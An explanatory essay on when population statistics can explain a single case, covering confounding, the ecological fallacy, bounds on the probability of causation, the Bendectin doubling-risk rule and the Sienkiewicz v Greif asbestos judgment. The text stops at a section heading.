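# From group patterns to individual causes: when population evidence explains one person's behaviour or one model output

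## Three steps from a pattern in a group to a cause in one case

Group-to-individual inference means using findings about a population to explain what happened to one of its members. Courts rely on it when someone blames a drug or a workplace for an illness, and doctors rely on it when they tell a patient why she fell ill. Researchers who study language models use it when they find a pattern of internal activity that accompanies a certain kind of answer across many prompts, and then ask whether that pattern produced one particular answer. In each setting, the finding about the population can be correct without establishing what caused the individual case.

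Suppose 30 out of 100 people who take a new drug fall ill, as do 12 out of 100 comparable people who do not take it. Ann took the drug and fell ill. Did the drug make her ill? The figures come from *Bounding the Probability of Causation in Mediation Analysis* by Dawid, Murtas and Musio (2018), where the outcome is death rather than illness. If we assume a proper experiment and ignore chance variation in small samples, they are about as good as group evidence gets.

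People who argue about cases like Ann's often treat three different inferences as one. The first goes from a correlation within a group to a cause in that group. The second goes from differences between aggregates, such as states or schools, to differences between the people in them. The third goes from an average effect to the cause of a single outcome. These inferences fail for different reasons, and better data fix only some of these failures.

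### From correlation to cause within a group

People who take a drug usually differ from people who do not, if only because they had some reason to take it. When such a difference produces some or all of the association between the drug and an illness, statisticians call this confounding.

A real example is benfluorex, a diabetes drug that the French company Servier sold as Mediator and that many people took to lose weight. Irène Frachon and colleagues compared 27 patients who had unexplained heart valve disease with 54 controls. Nineteen of the patients had taken benfluorex, against three of the controls. That gives an odds ratio (the odds of having taken the drug among the patients, divided by the odds among the controls) of about 40. But overweight people and diabetics were the most likely to take benfluorex, and their hearts may differ from other people's for reasons unconnected with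 the drug. Dawid, Musio and Fienberg (2018), in *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality*, report that when Frachon's team adjusted for body mass, diabetes and use of a related diet drug, the ratio fell to 17.1 (95% confidence interval 3.5 to 83), which is still a strong association. Weill and colleagues studied the records of over a million diabetic patients and found a relative risk of 3.1 for hospital admission with valve disease. Relative risk is the rate of the outcome among the exposed divided by the rate among the unexposed; in Ann's example it is 30 over 12, or 2.5.

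Adjustment can only account for differences that somebody measured. An experiment that assigns the drug at random does better, because the two groups then differ in everything else only by chance. We are assuming that Ann's figures of 30 and 12 come from such an experiment, so the step from correlation to cause is safe in her case.

### From aggregates to the people in them

Ann's table counts individual people, but researchers often have no such table. Ballots are secret and census offices publish totals for areas, so researchers compare places and draw conclusions about people. Sociologists had been doing this for decades when W. S. Robinson's *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* (1950) showed that such conclusions could be badly wrong.

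Robinson used the 1930 United States census, which did allow a count of persons. Among people aged ten and over, about 1.3 million of 13.2 million foreign-born residents were illiterate, or 9.9%. Among the native-born it was 2.6 million of 84.1 million, or 3.1%. Immigrants were therefore more often illiterate, and the correlation across individuals was +0.118 on a scale that runs from −1 to +1. Then Robinson took the percentage of foreign-born and the percentage of illiterates in each state and correlated those. The result was −0.526. With the country cut into nine large divisions instead of states it was −0.619. A reader with only the state figures would have concluded that immigrants read better than natives. (Te Grotenhuis, Eisinga and Subramanian found in 2011 that Robinson had used the wrong state data, and put the corrected value at −0.46. The sign stays negative.)

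The explanation is that immigrants tended to settle in states where the natives were more literate. In a state of 100 people with 20 foreign-born and 10 illiterate, all ten illiterate people might be immigrants, or none might be, and the state's two percentages would be the same. In Robinson's terms, the margins of the table do not fix the numbers inside it. A correlation between states uses only the margins, so it can differ from the correlation between individuals, which depends on the numbers inside the table.

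Even when a group-level correlation has the right sign, its size can be far off. For race and illiteracy, Robinson found a correlation of 0.203 across individuals, 0.773 across states and 0.946 across the nine divisions. The sociologist Glenn Firebaugh later argued that region, the South versus the rest of the country, really determined illiteracy in these data. Consistent with this, Forcina and Pellegrino (2014), in *Estimation of voter transitions and the Ecological fallacy*, plot the rates and find that states with a larger Black population had higher illiteracy among both Black and native-born white residents. More generally, aggregate data mislead about individuals whenever the rate within a group rises or falls with that group's share of the local population.

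George Wallace's 1968 presidential campaign, which he ran on a segregationist platform, illustrates the mistake. *The Role of Confounders and Linearity in Ecological Inference* (Kuriwaki and McCartan, 2026) shows that in South Carolina he did worse in counties with more Black residents. In North Carolina he did better in such counties, because white voters there supported him more strongly where more of their neighbours were Black. A naive reading would be that Black North Carolinians voted for a man who campaigned against their civil rights, but an academic survey at the time found that 0.3% of Black voters in the former Confederate states reported voting for him.

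Researchers still disagree about how much to trust such inferences. Robinson argued that correlations between areas cannot stand in for correlations between individuals. Kuriwaki and McCartan think the estimates are credible if the researcher can identify and measure the characteristics of places that distort them. Forcina and Pellegrino give a reason to doubt that this will always work. If voters respond to their own unemployment rather than the unemployment around them, the researcher needs to know how many of each party's supporters were out of work, which can't be worked out from the local average. The dispute matters in practice because American lawyers regularly use these methods in voting-rights cases to estimate how far Black and white voters back different candidates. When Kuriwaki and McCartan tested the methods on data where the true answer was known, all of the methods tended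 to overestimate the divide.

*The individualistic fallacy, ecological studies and instrumental variables*, a paper on epidemiological method, describes how Robinson's warning led to a belief in "individualistic primacy", the idea that associations between individuals are by their nature closer to the causal truth. Using data on individuals avoids the error about aggregates, but these associations can still be confounded. Robinson's correlation of +0.118 correctly describes individuals, but it doesn't show whether being born abroad made anyone illiterate, because a lack of schooling could account for all of it.

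### From an average effect to the cause of one outcome

If Ann's table counts people and the experiment removed confounding, then the drug causes the rate of illness to rise from 12% to 30%. This still does not show whether the drug made Ann ill.

Dawid and colleagues illustrate the gap with an imaginary lawsuit over benfluorex. A woman with valve disease sues the manufacturer, and her expert cites the French studies as evidence that the drug can cause valve disease. Dawid and colleagues argue that even perfect evidence for this claim would bear only very indirectly on whether the drug caused this woman's disease, which the court has to decide. Lawyers call the expert's claim general causation, meaning that a factor can cause an outcome in at least some members of a population. Specific causation means that the factor did cause the outcome in a given case.

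Philosophers draw nearly the same distinction between type causation, which relates kinds of event ("smoking causes lung cancer"), and token causation, which relates particular events ("Ann's smoking caused Ann's cancer"). A type claim can be true when the matching token claim is false. Smoking causes lung cancer, but a particular smoker's tumour may have come from radon in the cellar. A particular event can also have the opposite of its usual effect, as when a seat belt, which generally saves lives, traps a driver in a burning car.

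Statisticians have their own version of this distinction, based on when someone asks the question. If Ann has a headache and wonders whether aspirin would relieve it, she is asking about the effects of causes. If she has already taken aspirin, felt better half an hour later, and wonders whether the aspirin was responsible, she is asking about the causes of effects. Suppose a good trial found that 30% of people with headaches recover within half an hour if they take aspirin and 12% if they do not. If Ann resembles the people in the trial, these two rates are all she needs to decide that she should take the pill, but they do not establish whether aspirin relieved a headache that has already gone. John Stuart Mill remarked in 1843 that the effects of causes are "far more accessible to our study", and Dawid and colleagues think his warning has largely gone unheeded.

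Ann knows that she took the aspirin and that her headache went away. She does not know the counterfactual, which is what would have happened to her headache if she had not taken the aspirin. Bayes' theorem, the rule for reasoning from an observed effect to the probability of each possible cause, does not help her here, because she is not uncertain about either event. Laplace nevertheless introduced the subject by using the theorem to treat the later question as the earlier one in reverse.

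Statisticians give each person two potential outcomes, one with an exposure, such as taking a drug, and one without it. They treat both as fixed before the person takes or declines the drug, but researchers can observe only one of them. Repeated tests on the same person partly overcome this problem for recurring headaches, but not for an illness that occurs only once.

Two potential outcomes, each either ill or well, give four types of people. Some would fall ill whether or not they took the drug. Some would fall ill only if they took it, so the drug harms them. Some would fall ill only if they did not take it, so it protects them. The rest would stay well either way.

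In the drug trial, 30 of the 100 people who took the drug fell ill, compared with 12 of the 100 who did not take it. The people who fall ill on the drug are those who would be ill either way plus those it harms, so these two types add up to 30. The people who fall ill without it are those who would be ill either way plus those it protects, so these add up to 12. The trial gives no other constraints, and two very different populations satisfy both.

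| Type of person, per 100 | Drug protects nobody | Nobody is ill either way |
|---|---|---|
| Ill either way | 12 | 0 |
| Harmed by the drug | 18 | 30 |
| Protected by the drug | 0 | 12 |
| Well either way | 70 | 58 |
| Ill if all take the drug | 30 | 30 |
| Ill if none take it | 12 | 12 |
| Illnesses on the drug that it caused | 18 of 30 | 30 of 30 |

In the population where the drug protects nobody, 12 of the 30 who fell ill on it would have fallen ill anyway, and Ann may be one of them. In the other population, the drug caused all 30 illnesses and prevented 12 others. The net effect in both is 18 extra illnesses per 100 people. Splits in between also fit, such as 6 people ill either way, 24 made ill by the drug, 6 protected by it and 64 well either way. A trial of ten million people would not show which split is right, since it would only measure the 30% and the 12% more exactly.

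This is Robinson's problem again, with potential outcomes in place of birth and literacy. The trial gives only the table's margins, but the question about Ann concerns the cells inside it. Kuriwaki and McCartan work out the parallel formally. The one difference is that Ann's case is harder, because nobody can go back and observe her without the drug, whereas a census taker can collect the missing numbers about immigrants by going door to door.

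The quantity that a court would like to have is the probability of causation: the probability that an exposed person who had the outcome would not have had it without the exposure. Dawid and colleagues write it as

PC = P(R₀ = 0 | E = 1, R₁ = 1, H).

Here E = 1 means that Ann took the drug, R₁ = 1 that she fell ill on it, and R₀ = 0 that she would have stayed well without it. H stands for everything else known about her. The trial data alone place this probability between 18/30 (60%) and 30/30 (100%). The lower end depends only on the relative risk, which is why a doubled risk has a special standing in civil courts. If we knew that the drug never protects anyone, the probability would be exactly 60%. The trial gives no grounds for that assumption, though pharmacologists might have some.

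More evidence can narrow the range, and it does not always have to be about Ann. Dawid and colleagues imagine that half the population has some inherited or other pre-existing trait. Among people with the trait, 60% fall ill on the drug and none fall ill off it. Among people without the trait, none fall ill on the drug and 24% fall ill off it. The averages across the population are the same 30% and 12%. Nobody has examined Ann, but she took the drug and fell ill, so she must have the trait. Since people with the trait stay well without the drug, the probability of causation is 100%.

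In the next example, the drug caused illness even though people who took it fell ill less often than those who declined it. Alongside the trial, there is a record of 200 people who chose for themselves whether to take the drug. Of the 100 who took it, 18 fell ill, and of the 100 who declined, 24 did. The trial puts the rate of illness without the drug at 12%, so 24 of the 200 would have fallen ill if nobody had taken it. The decliners account for all 24, so none of the takers would have fallen ill without the drug, and it caused all 18 of their illnesses. If Ann, like them, chose to take the drug, it caused her illness.

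Knowing the mechanism can instead lower the upper limit. Suppose the drug acts only by provoking a bodily reaction, which occurs in 25% of people who take it and 2.5% of those who don't. Suppose also that 90% of people with the reaction fall ill, compared with 10% of those without it. The overall rates of illness are again 30% and 12%. If nothing confounds either step, the upper limit drops from 100% to 76%, and the lower limit does not change.

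The question also needs to be made precise before anyone can answer it, because "without the exposure" can describe more than one alternative. When American states and other governments sued tobacco companies over the cost of treating smokers, the companies could reply that smokers die early and so save the health services money. Dawid and colleagues recount that courts have usually refused to hear this defence. Courts instead compare the actual world with one in which people live exactly as long as they did but are healthier because they smoked less. They chose that comparison as a matter of policy, which no study could have settled.

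All of these calculations apply other people's rates to Ann. The group that supplies the rates is called the reference class, and Ann belongs to many possible ones, such as women, people her age, and people with her other illnesses. If Ann has weak kidneys and the trial excluded such patients, her risk without the drug may not be 12%, and the limits of 60% and 100% may not apply to her either.

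## The Bendectin lawsuits: does a doubled risk show what caused one birth defect?

An American civil court has to find for one side, even when the evidence gives only a range of probabilities. In most injury cases, it finds for the plaintiff only if the defendant's product or conduct more likely than not caused the harm, which judges read as a probability above 50%. In the 1980s and 1990s, a long run of lawsuits over the morning-sickness drug Bendectin led several federal courts towards a rule that plaintiffs who rely on statistics must show that the drug more than doubled the risk. The arithmetic of Ann's case supports half of this rule. An increase that large is enough if the plaintiff resembles the people in the study, but a smaller increase does not show that something else caused the injury.

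### The evidence about Bendectin

Doctors prescribed Bendectin to about 17.5 million pregnant women in the United States between 1957 and 1982. Two children born with incompletely developed limbs, whose mothers had taken the drug while pregnant, sued the manufacturer, Merrell Dow. The case reached the Supreme Court, which sent it back to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Judge Alex Kozinski reviewed the children's evidence in that court's final opinion, *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals, Inc.* (1995).

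Birth defects of all kinds occur in 2–3% of births, with or without Bendectin, and limb defects in fewer than one birth in a thousand. Among 17.5 million pregnancies, up to 17,500 children could therefore have limb defects even if the drug had no effect. One mother who took Bendectin and had an affected child is almost no evidence against the drug. The relevant comparison is between mothers who took it and mothers who did not, and every published study had concluded that Bendectin does not cause birth defects.

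The plaintiffs countered with their own experts. Some had reanalysed other people's published studies and claimed to find a statistical link. Others relied on experiments in which the drug harmed animals, or on its chemical similarity to drugs suspected of causing birth defects. None of them had studied Bendectin and limb defects before the lawyers hired them, and none had published on Bendectin in a scientific journal.

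The trial court dismissed the case before it reached a jury, and the Ninth Circuit agreed, because scientists did not generally accept the experts' methods. General acceptance had been the test for scientific evidence since a 1923 ruling. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), the Supreme Court held that the Federal Rules of Evidence had replaced that test. Judges now had to decide for themselves whether an expert had used scientific methods to reach a conclusion, and whether the testimony helped answer a question in the case. The justices called the second requirement "fit". They sent the case back to the Ninth Circuit, which used the fit requirement to introduce the doubling rule.

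### Why the Ninth Circuit asked for a doubled risk

Most of the plaintiffs' experts would say only that Bendectin was "capable of causing" limb defects. The plaintiffs' lawyer told the judges that if something can cause damage in humans, it does. Kozinski answered that the children had to prove that the drug caused their own defects, not just that it caused some. The plaintiffs had offered evidence of general causation, but California law required proof of specific causation.

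One expert, Dr Palmer, was willing to testify that Bendectin had injured these two children. He had looked at their medical records, which apparently showed when their mothers took the drug. But most birth defects have no known cause, and the court excluded his testimony because he could not explain how he had ruled out every other possible cause.

The plaintiffs still had their statistical evidence, and Kozinski did not object to statistical proof in principle. If 50 people who ate at the same restaurant come down with food poisoning that night, he wrote, we can infer that the food was bad even if nobody can test it. But he assumed a background rate of one limb defect per thousand births, so the plaintiffs had to show a rate above two per thousand among children whose mothers took Bendectin. At three per thousand, for example, one of the three affected children would have had the defect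 anyway, so the chance that the drug caused a given child's defect would be two in three, compared with one in three at a rate of 1.5 per thousand.

None of the plaintiffs' epidemiologists claimed that the drug had more than doubled the risk. The court therefore excluded their evidence and found for Merrell Dow. Other appeals courts had reached similar results. The Sixth Circuit held in *Turpin v. Merrell Dow* (1992, reproduced by Justia) that the evidence could not support a finding that Bendectin was more probably than not the cause.

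### The derivation, and the half of the rule that fails

Let p₁ be the risk of illness with the exposure and p₀ the risk without it, so the relative risk RR is p₁/p₀. Assume there is no confounding. A share *a* of the population would fall ill with or without the exposure, and a share *h* would fall ill only if exposed. So p₁ = *a* + *h*, and the probability of causation is *h*/p₁.

The people who would be ill either way are among those who fall ill without the exposure, so *a* is at most p₀. It follows that *h* is at least p₁ − p₀. Dividing by p₁ gives a lower limit of 1 − 1/RR, or zero if the exposure lowers the risk. For the upper limit, everyone whom the exposure harms would stay well without it, so *h* is at most 1 − p₀. Together:

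max(0, 1 − 1/RR) ≤ probability of causation ≤ min(1, (1 − p₀)/p₁).

The computer scientists Tian and Pearl (2000) report in *Probabilities of Causation* that nobody can narrow these limits without more data or another assumption.

| Risk if exposed | Risk if unexposed | Relative risk | Lowest probability of causation | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 12% | 2.5 | 60% | 100% |
| 18% | 12% | 1.5 | 33% | 100% |
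| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.0 | 0% | 100% |
| 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 33% | 44% |

The first row is for Ann's drug. Whenever the relative risk exceeds two, the whole range lies above 50%, so the plaintiff has met the standard of proof. Tian and Pearl therefore call the courts' practice a conservative reading of "more probable than not".

The rule goes wrong in the second row. Kozinski wrote that a relative risk below two "actually tends to disprove legal causation", but a risk of 18% against 12% is compatible with any probability of causation from 33% to 100%. A plaintiff with only this evidence should lose because she has not met her burden of proof. The defendant has not disproved causation, though, and that difference matters once she has other evidence.

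A relative risk below two can disprove causation when the illness is very common, as in the last row. In that row, 60% of people fall ill without the exposure, so the exposure can harm at most the other 40%. Since 90% of exposed people fall ill, it can account for at most 40 of every 90 cases among them. The diseases people sue over are usually much rarer, and for a rare disease the upper limit on the share of cases the exposure caused is always 100%.

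Even for Bendectin it is 100%. The third row uses the court's background rate and assumes that the drug makes no difference to the overall rate of limb defects. The figures would be the same if Bendectin had caused every limb defect among the exposed children while preventing an equal number in others. Nobody had reason to believe this, because it would take two opposite effects of equal size and the plaintiffs had no good evidence for either. Their case failed at general causation, so Merrell Dow would have deserved to win even without a rule about doubling.

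### When the lower limit is the true value

If the exposure never protects anyone, everyone who would fall ill without it would also fall ill with it, so *a* equals p₀ and the probability of causation is exactly 1 − 1/RR. A relative risk of 1.5 means a one-in-three chance that the exposure caused the illness only under this assumption. Tian and Pearl note that epidemiologists commonly treat 1 − 1/RR as the probability of causation, and that writers on the subject rarely state the two assumptions behind it, that there is no confounding and that the exposure never protects anyone.

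Dawid, Humphreys and Musio (2019), in *Bounding Causes of Effects with Mediators*, say that the assumption is hard to justify without outside knowledge, such as how the exposure works. Chaoge, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilities of Causation for Continuous Outcomes*, consider it restrictive wherever people's responses differ a lot. The assumption may not hold for Bendectin. The judges in *Turpin* noted that severe morning sickness can permanently injure the unborn child, so a drug that relieves it might well protect some children, though perhaps not from limb defects.

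Data can sometimes show that the assumption is false, and Tian and Pearl offer a simple check. If a drug never protects anyone, the rate of illness in a population where only some people take it must lie between the trial's rates for people given the drug and people not given it. A rate outside that range means that the drug protects some people or that the trial recruited a different sort of patient. A rate inside the range doesn't show whether the assumption is true.

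Chaoge and colleagues recommend the weaker assumption that people prone to the illness with the exposure also tend to be prone to it without the exposure. With Ann's figures, this assumption lowers the upper limit from 100% to 88%, the share of people who stay well without the drug. For a limb defect with a rate of one per thousand, the limit would fall only to 99.9%.

### Diseases that would have come anyway, but later

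The reasoning so far counts each person as either ill or well. That is reasonable for a limb defect, because the limb either forms properly or does not. For cancer or heart disease, the age at which a person falls ill also matters. Since the late 1980s, the epidemiologists Sander Greenland and James Robins have objected that an exposure can bring on a disease earlier in people who would have developed it eventually. The exposure may then have harmed many more people than the excess number of cases suggests.

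Suppose that ten of 1,000 unexposed people fall ill each year between the ages of 60 and 70, and ten of 1,000 similar exposed people fall ill each year between 55 and 65. Each group has 100 cases in all. Researchers who count the cases at age 68 will find 100 among the exposed and 80 among the unexposed, so the relative risk is 1.25 and 1 − 1/RR is 20%. The same figures would result if the exposure had brought every case forward by five years. In that case, all 100 exposed people who fell ill would have lost five healthy years to the exposure, but their claims would fail under the doubling rule because the relative risk is below 2.

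The 20% is correct as the share of exposed patients who would still have been well at 68 without the exposure. It leaves out a man who fell ill at 60 instead of 65, because he would have been ill by 68 anyway, even though the exposure made him ill five years earlier. Assuming that the exposure protects nobody therefore isn't enough to make the rule work. That assumption holds in this example, and 1 − 1/RR still leaves out four-fifths of the people the exposure harmed.

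A larger study would not show how many people the exposure harmed. Both groups would have the same number of cases at every age if the exposure had no effect on the 50 people who were due to fall ill between 60 and 65, and brought the other 50 cases forward by ten years. In that case, it would have harmed only half the patients.

Tortini's *ALI Reporters Are Snookered by Racette Fallacy* (2015), a post on a defence lawyer's blog, argues that early onset is not a problem for the rule because epidemiologists can calculate separate relative risks for different periods after the first exposure. In the example above, this would help a plaintiff who fell ill at 57, because no unexposed person falls ill at that age. It would not help one who fell ill at 62, when new cases appear at the same pace in both groups. The exposure may have made him ill five years earlier or had no effect on him, and the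 relative risk for that period cannot show which.

The philosopher Alex Broadbent makes a related criticism in *Philosophy of Epidemiology* (2013). Anyone who counts only the excess cases as caused by the exposure assumes that it played no part in the rest, but it may have contributed to illnesses that other causes would otherwise have produced. How much this should matter to a court depends on how the court defines a cause. Most American courts ask whether the plaintiff would have escaped the harm but for the defendant's conduct, so a contribution that made no difference does not count. Greenland and Robins's objection still applies under that test if the court regards five years of lost health as a harm.

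### Doubling as a workable threshold

Kozinski conceded in a footnote that the rule would produce unjust results. If a drug raises the risk without doubling it, some people it injured will get nothing. If courts instead paid everyone the drug might have injured, most of the money would go to people whose injuries had another cause. He thought some unfairness was inevitable when courts must rely on probabilities, and he left the choice between the two rules to the states.

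His footnote becomes a fair defence of the threshold once numbers are added. Suppose a million people take a drug and the background rate of some injury is one per thousand. At a relative risk of 1.8, there will be 1,800 injuries, 800 of them caused by the drug if it protects nobody. A court would get 800 cases wrong by rejecting every claim and 1,000 wrong by paying every claim. At a relative risk of 2.2, the drug causes 1,200 of the 2,200 injuries, so rejecting every claim produces 1,200 errors and paying every claim still produces 1,000. If a court must treat all the plaintiffs alike, it therefore makes the fewest errors by rejecting their claims when the relative risk is below two and paying them when it is above two.

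This defence equates the number of cases the drug caused with the number of excess cases. If the drug also protects some people, or brings on the injury early in others, it has harmed more people than the excess count indicates. The threshold should then be lower than two, but the studies cannot show how much lower.

The Ninth Circuit applied the rule less rigidly than its remark about disproof suggests. In another footnote, Kozinski allowed that a plaintiff could combine a relative risk below two with other evidence. He imagined a birth defect associated with both smoking and drinking, and a mother who smoked but never drank. Suppose the defect occurs in 10 of every 10,000 births to women who do neither, 22 if they only smoke, 40 if they only drink and 52 if they do both. If half of all women drink, the average is 37 among smokers and 25 among non-smokers, a relative risk of about 1.5. Among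 non-drinkers the rates are 22 and 10, a relative risk of 2.2, so her lawyer can meet the standard without a new theory of causation by comparing her only with other women who don't drink. The Bendectin plaintiffs could not make this kind of argument because their experts did not try to distinguish them from the women in the studies.

Lawyers outside the court have treated a doubled risk more as enough to permit a verdict for the plaintiff than as a requirement for one. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, practitioners and professors, publishes summaries of American law that courts often follow. A draft of its *Restatement of the Law Torts* (2005) accepts the reasoning as "a reasonable basis" for deciding specific causation when there is no more particular evidence about the plaintiff. According to the draft, courts generally let a jury decide once a sound study finds a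 relative risk above two. The jury may then find for or against the plaintiff.

The drafters added that the plaintiff should be comparable to the people in the study in dose, age, general health and exposure to other causes. Ruling out some of those other causes can raise the probability that the exposure caused the harm above what the study alone would give. The drafters also criticised courts that had turned scientific conventions into fixed legal requirements. They named the Bendectin litigation as the worst example, because one court had required every plaintiff to present statistically significant epidemiological evidence.

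The judges' handbook has moved in the same direction. The Federal Judicial Center, the research and education agency of the federal courts, published the first *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* in 1994. It appeared to endorse the doubling rule, and Tortini recounts that defence lawyers quickly embraced the rule. By the third edition, the epidemiology chapter listed early onset as a case where a doubled risk is not a reliable guide to the probability of causation. The fourth edition came out on 31 December 2025, and the law firm Dechert expects courts to consult it when they decide whether to admit expert evidence. Tortini's *The 4th Reference Manual's Treatment of Genetic Causes of Disease* (2026) reports, after a quick comparison, that much of the epidemiology chapter carries over from the third. Judges who look up the rule are therefore likely to find it along with its qualifications.

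The Manual and the Restatement are not independent authorities on this point. The law professor Michael Green co-wrote the Manual's epidemiology chapter in the first and fourth editions and was one of the two scholars who drafted the Restatement.

### Narrowing the range

A plaintiff whose relative risk is below two can also try to raise the lower limit with more data. Tian and Pearl's paper illustrates this with an invented lawsuit. Mr A took a drug to relieve a symptom of his disease, and died. In a trial of the drug, 16 of 1,000 patients who received it died, as did 14 of 1,000 who did not. The relative risk is 1.14, so Mr A's family has no case under the Ninth Circuit's rule.

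The family's lawyer then produces records of patients who, like Mr A, chose for themselves whether to take the drug. Of the 1,000 who took it, 2 died, compared with 28 of the 1,000 who avoided it. The reasoning is the same as for Ann's drug. At the trial's rate, 28 of these 2,000 patients would have died if nobody had taken the drug, and the patients who avoided it already account for all 28. The 2 who took it and died would therefore have survived without it, so the probability of causation is 100%.

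The information here comes from confounding, which is the usual objection to such records. Patients who were already dying did not take the drug, so those who took it and died cannot have been dying beforehand.

Tian and Pearl admit that they contrived the numbers, and the result is very fragile. If 15 patients had died without the drug in the trial instead of 14, then 30 of the 2,000 would have died if nobody had taken it, including two of those who did take it. If those two are the same two who took the drug and died, the drug killed nobody. If they are two others whom the drug saved, it killed both of the users who died. One more death in the trial changes the answer from 100% to anywhere between 0% and 100%, and a difference of one death could easily occur by chance in a group of 1,000 patients. The two sets of patients also have to come from the same population. A court would need very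 large and well-matched studies before it could rely on this method.

A second way to narrow the range is to use traits that people had before the exposure. *Causes of Effects* (Mueller, Li and Pearl, 2021) describes a drug whose maker boasts that 68% of patients who chose it recovered, compared with 54% of those who did not. Men were more likely than women to choose the drug, and more likely to recover whether or not they took it. Among women, 1% recovered with the drug and 11% without it. Among men, 88% recovered with it and 98% without it.

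If we adjust for sex to remove the confounding and then use only the overall averages, the share of patients who recovered only because of the drug could be anything up to 30%. Looking at each sex separately lowers that limit to about 1%. Hardly any women recover on the drug and nearly all men recover without it, so hardly any patients of either sex can have recovered because of it.

The same authors show that the correct range for a population can be far from the correct range for one of its members. They imagine an epidemic, a vaccine, and a population split equally between two ancestries. Among people of the first ancestry, 75% survive if vaccinated and 20% if not. Among people of the second, 25% survive if vaccinated and 60% if not. The overall averages alone put the probability that a person would survive if vaccinated but die if not between 10% and 50%. For someone of the first ancestry,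 that probability is between 55% and 75%, entirely above the population's range. For someone of the second, it is at most 25%.

Lawyers and doctors can also look for evidence about the steps between cause and effect in the particular case. Dawid and two co-authors illustrate this with 121 dominoes in a row. Each domino has a 99.5% chance of falling if the one before it falls, and a 0.5% chance if it does not. Somebody knocks over the first, and later the last is found lying down. The lower limit on the probability that the first domino caused the last to fall is 46.1%, just short of what a civil court requires.

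Suppose an investigator may look at one more domino. If she picks the second and finds it down, the lower limit rises only to 46.3%, because she fully expected that. If she picks the middle one and finds it down, the limit rises to 50.1%, which is enough to hold the first domino liable. If the domino she checks is still standing, the lower limit drops to zero.

Dawid and colleagues conclude that evidence of this kind is better at ruling out a suspected cause than at confirming one. In another of their examples, a medicine raises the share of healthy children from one third to two thirds, so the chance that it helped a healthy child who took it is at least 50%. If the medicine works through a long series of similar steps, and an investigator confirms every one of them in that child, the lower limit rises only to 58%. Nobody could have tried this for Bendectin because, as Kozinski noted, scientists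 did not know the steps by which any drug stunts a limb. They therefore had no intermediate steps to look for in the two children.

### Blame for the past and decisions about the future

Mueller, Li and Pearl want to use quantities like these to choose treatments as well as to assign blame. In another of their examples, doctors have to decide whom to vaccinate first when a vaccine is scarce. Mueller, Li and Pearl would give priority to the group with the larger share of people who would survive with the vaccine and die without it. In the trial, 57% of people over sixty survive the epidemic if vaccinated and 37% if not, while 55% of younger people survive if vaccinated and 45% if not. The vaccine seems to help the old more, but the trial alone shows only that the share is between 20% and 57% among the old and between 10% and 55% among the young. With records of who chose vaccination, they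 say, the ranges might narrow to 20–40% for the old and 40–55% for the young, which would put the young first.

The statisticians Philip Dawid and Stephen Senn reject this approach in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals* (2023). They argue that a doctor should compare the expected results of each treatment for patients like hers, and that how the same patient would have fared under the other treatment is irrelevant to the choice.

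The vaccine example supports them. Vaccinating 100 young people produces 10 more survivors. If the vaccine saves at least 40 of them, as the narrower range implies, it must kill at least 30 who would have lived without it. Vaccinating 100 older people produces 20 more survivors. Doctors who counted only the people saved would vaccinate the young first, and for every 100 doses, 10 more people would die than if they had started with older people.

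## Sienkiewicz v Greif: one asbestos death and the demand for evidence about the individual

Enid Costello died in January 2006, aged 74, of mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs that is almost always caused by asbestos. Between 1966 and 1984 she had worked at a steel drum factory in Ellesmere Port, Cheshire. She worked mostly in an office, but she also walked through parts of the factory where the air contained asbestos dust. Her daughter, Karen Sienkiewicz, sued Greif, the company that had taken over the business.

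Unlike the Bendectin plaintiffs, she had no trouble proving general causation, because nobody doubted that asbestos causes mesothelioma. Her difficulty was that people across most of Britain breathe in a little asbestos from the ordinary air. According to the UK Supreme Court's judgment in *Sienkiewicz v Greif (UK) Limited* (2011), the trial judge, Judge Main, put Mrs Costello's risk from the general air at 24 in a million and found that her work had raised it to 28.39 in a million, an increase of 18%.

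If the factory dust caused only the excess cases, the chance that it caused hers was 4.39 in 28.39, or about 15%. Judge Main dismissed the claim because the dust had not doubled her risk. He added that "the bottom line is that it was caused by her environmental exposure". That repeats the mistake in Kozinski's remark about disproof, because the figures did not establish what had caused the tumour.

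No test can show which asbestos fibres caused a tumour or where they came from, so doctors could not trace this one to its source by examining it. A cell needs six or seven genetic alterations before it turns malignant, and asbestos fibres may cause several of them. The fibres may also suppress the "natural killer" cells that would otherwise destroy the altered cell. The first malignant cell typically appears 30 years or more after the exposure, and at least five more years pass before anyone can diagnose the disease. By then, even people who never worked with asbestos usually have millions of fibres in their lungs.

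Scientists once thought that a single fibre probably triggered the disease. If so, the chance that the fatal fibre came from the factory would equal the factory's share of all the asbestos Mrs Costello had breathed. But scientists had abandoned this theory by 2011, and fibres from different periods may well act together. If they do, the factory dust could have contributed to a tumour that the general air would have caused anyway, perhaps later, and the 15% figure excludes such contributions.

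### The Fairchild exception

English law normally requires a claimant to prove that she would probably not have been harmed but for the defendant's wrongdoing. Lord Phillips, who presided in the UK Supreme Court, gave the example of four employers who each wrongfully supply a quarter of the asbestos breathed by a man who develops mesothelioma. Under this rule, each employer can argue that one of the others probably caused the illness, so all four escape liability, even though the illness certainly came from their wrongdoing.

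In *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002) the House of Lords, then the highest court, made an exception for such cases. If scientific evidence cannot show which exposure caused the disease, an employer is liable for having "materially increased the risk" of it. Lord Bingham accepted that an employer might have to pay for an illness it had not caused, but he thought it a much greater injustice to leave the victim without compensation.

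The judges built on an older case about a man who worked in a brick kiln. His employer provided no showers, so he cycled home caked in dust and developed dermatitis. Nobody could show that a shower would have prevented the disease, but the House of Lords let him recover damages because the lack of showers had added to his risk.

In 2006 the House of Lords extended the exception to people who had breathed some of the asbestos through nobody's fault, or through their own. To balance this, it limited each employer's liability to its share of the risk. Within the year, Parliament reversed that limit for mesothelioma only, making every liable employer responsible for all the damages.

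Greif therefore had to pay full damages for increasing the risk by 18%. In a second appeal, decided together with Mrs Costello's, a local council had to pay £240,000 over the death of a 49-year-old woman who had breathed dust from damaged ceiling tiles as a pupil at one of its schools. Lady Hale acknowledged that a defendant who probably did not cause the disease must now pay full damages, and wrote that she could see no answer to this. Lord Brown agreed that the claims had to succeed but thought the position thoroughly unsatisfactory, and concluded that "the law tampers with the 'but for' test of causation at its peril".

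### Seven judges on the doubled-risk test

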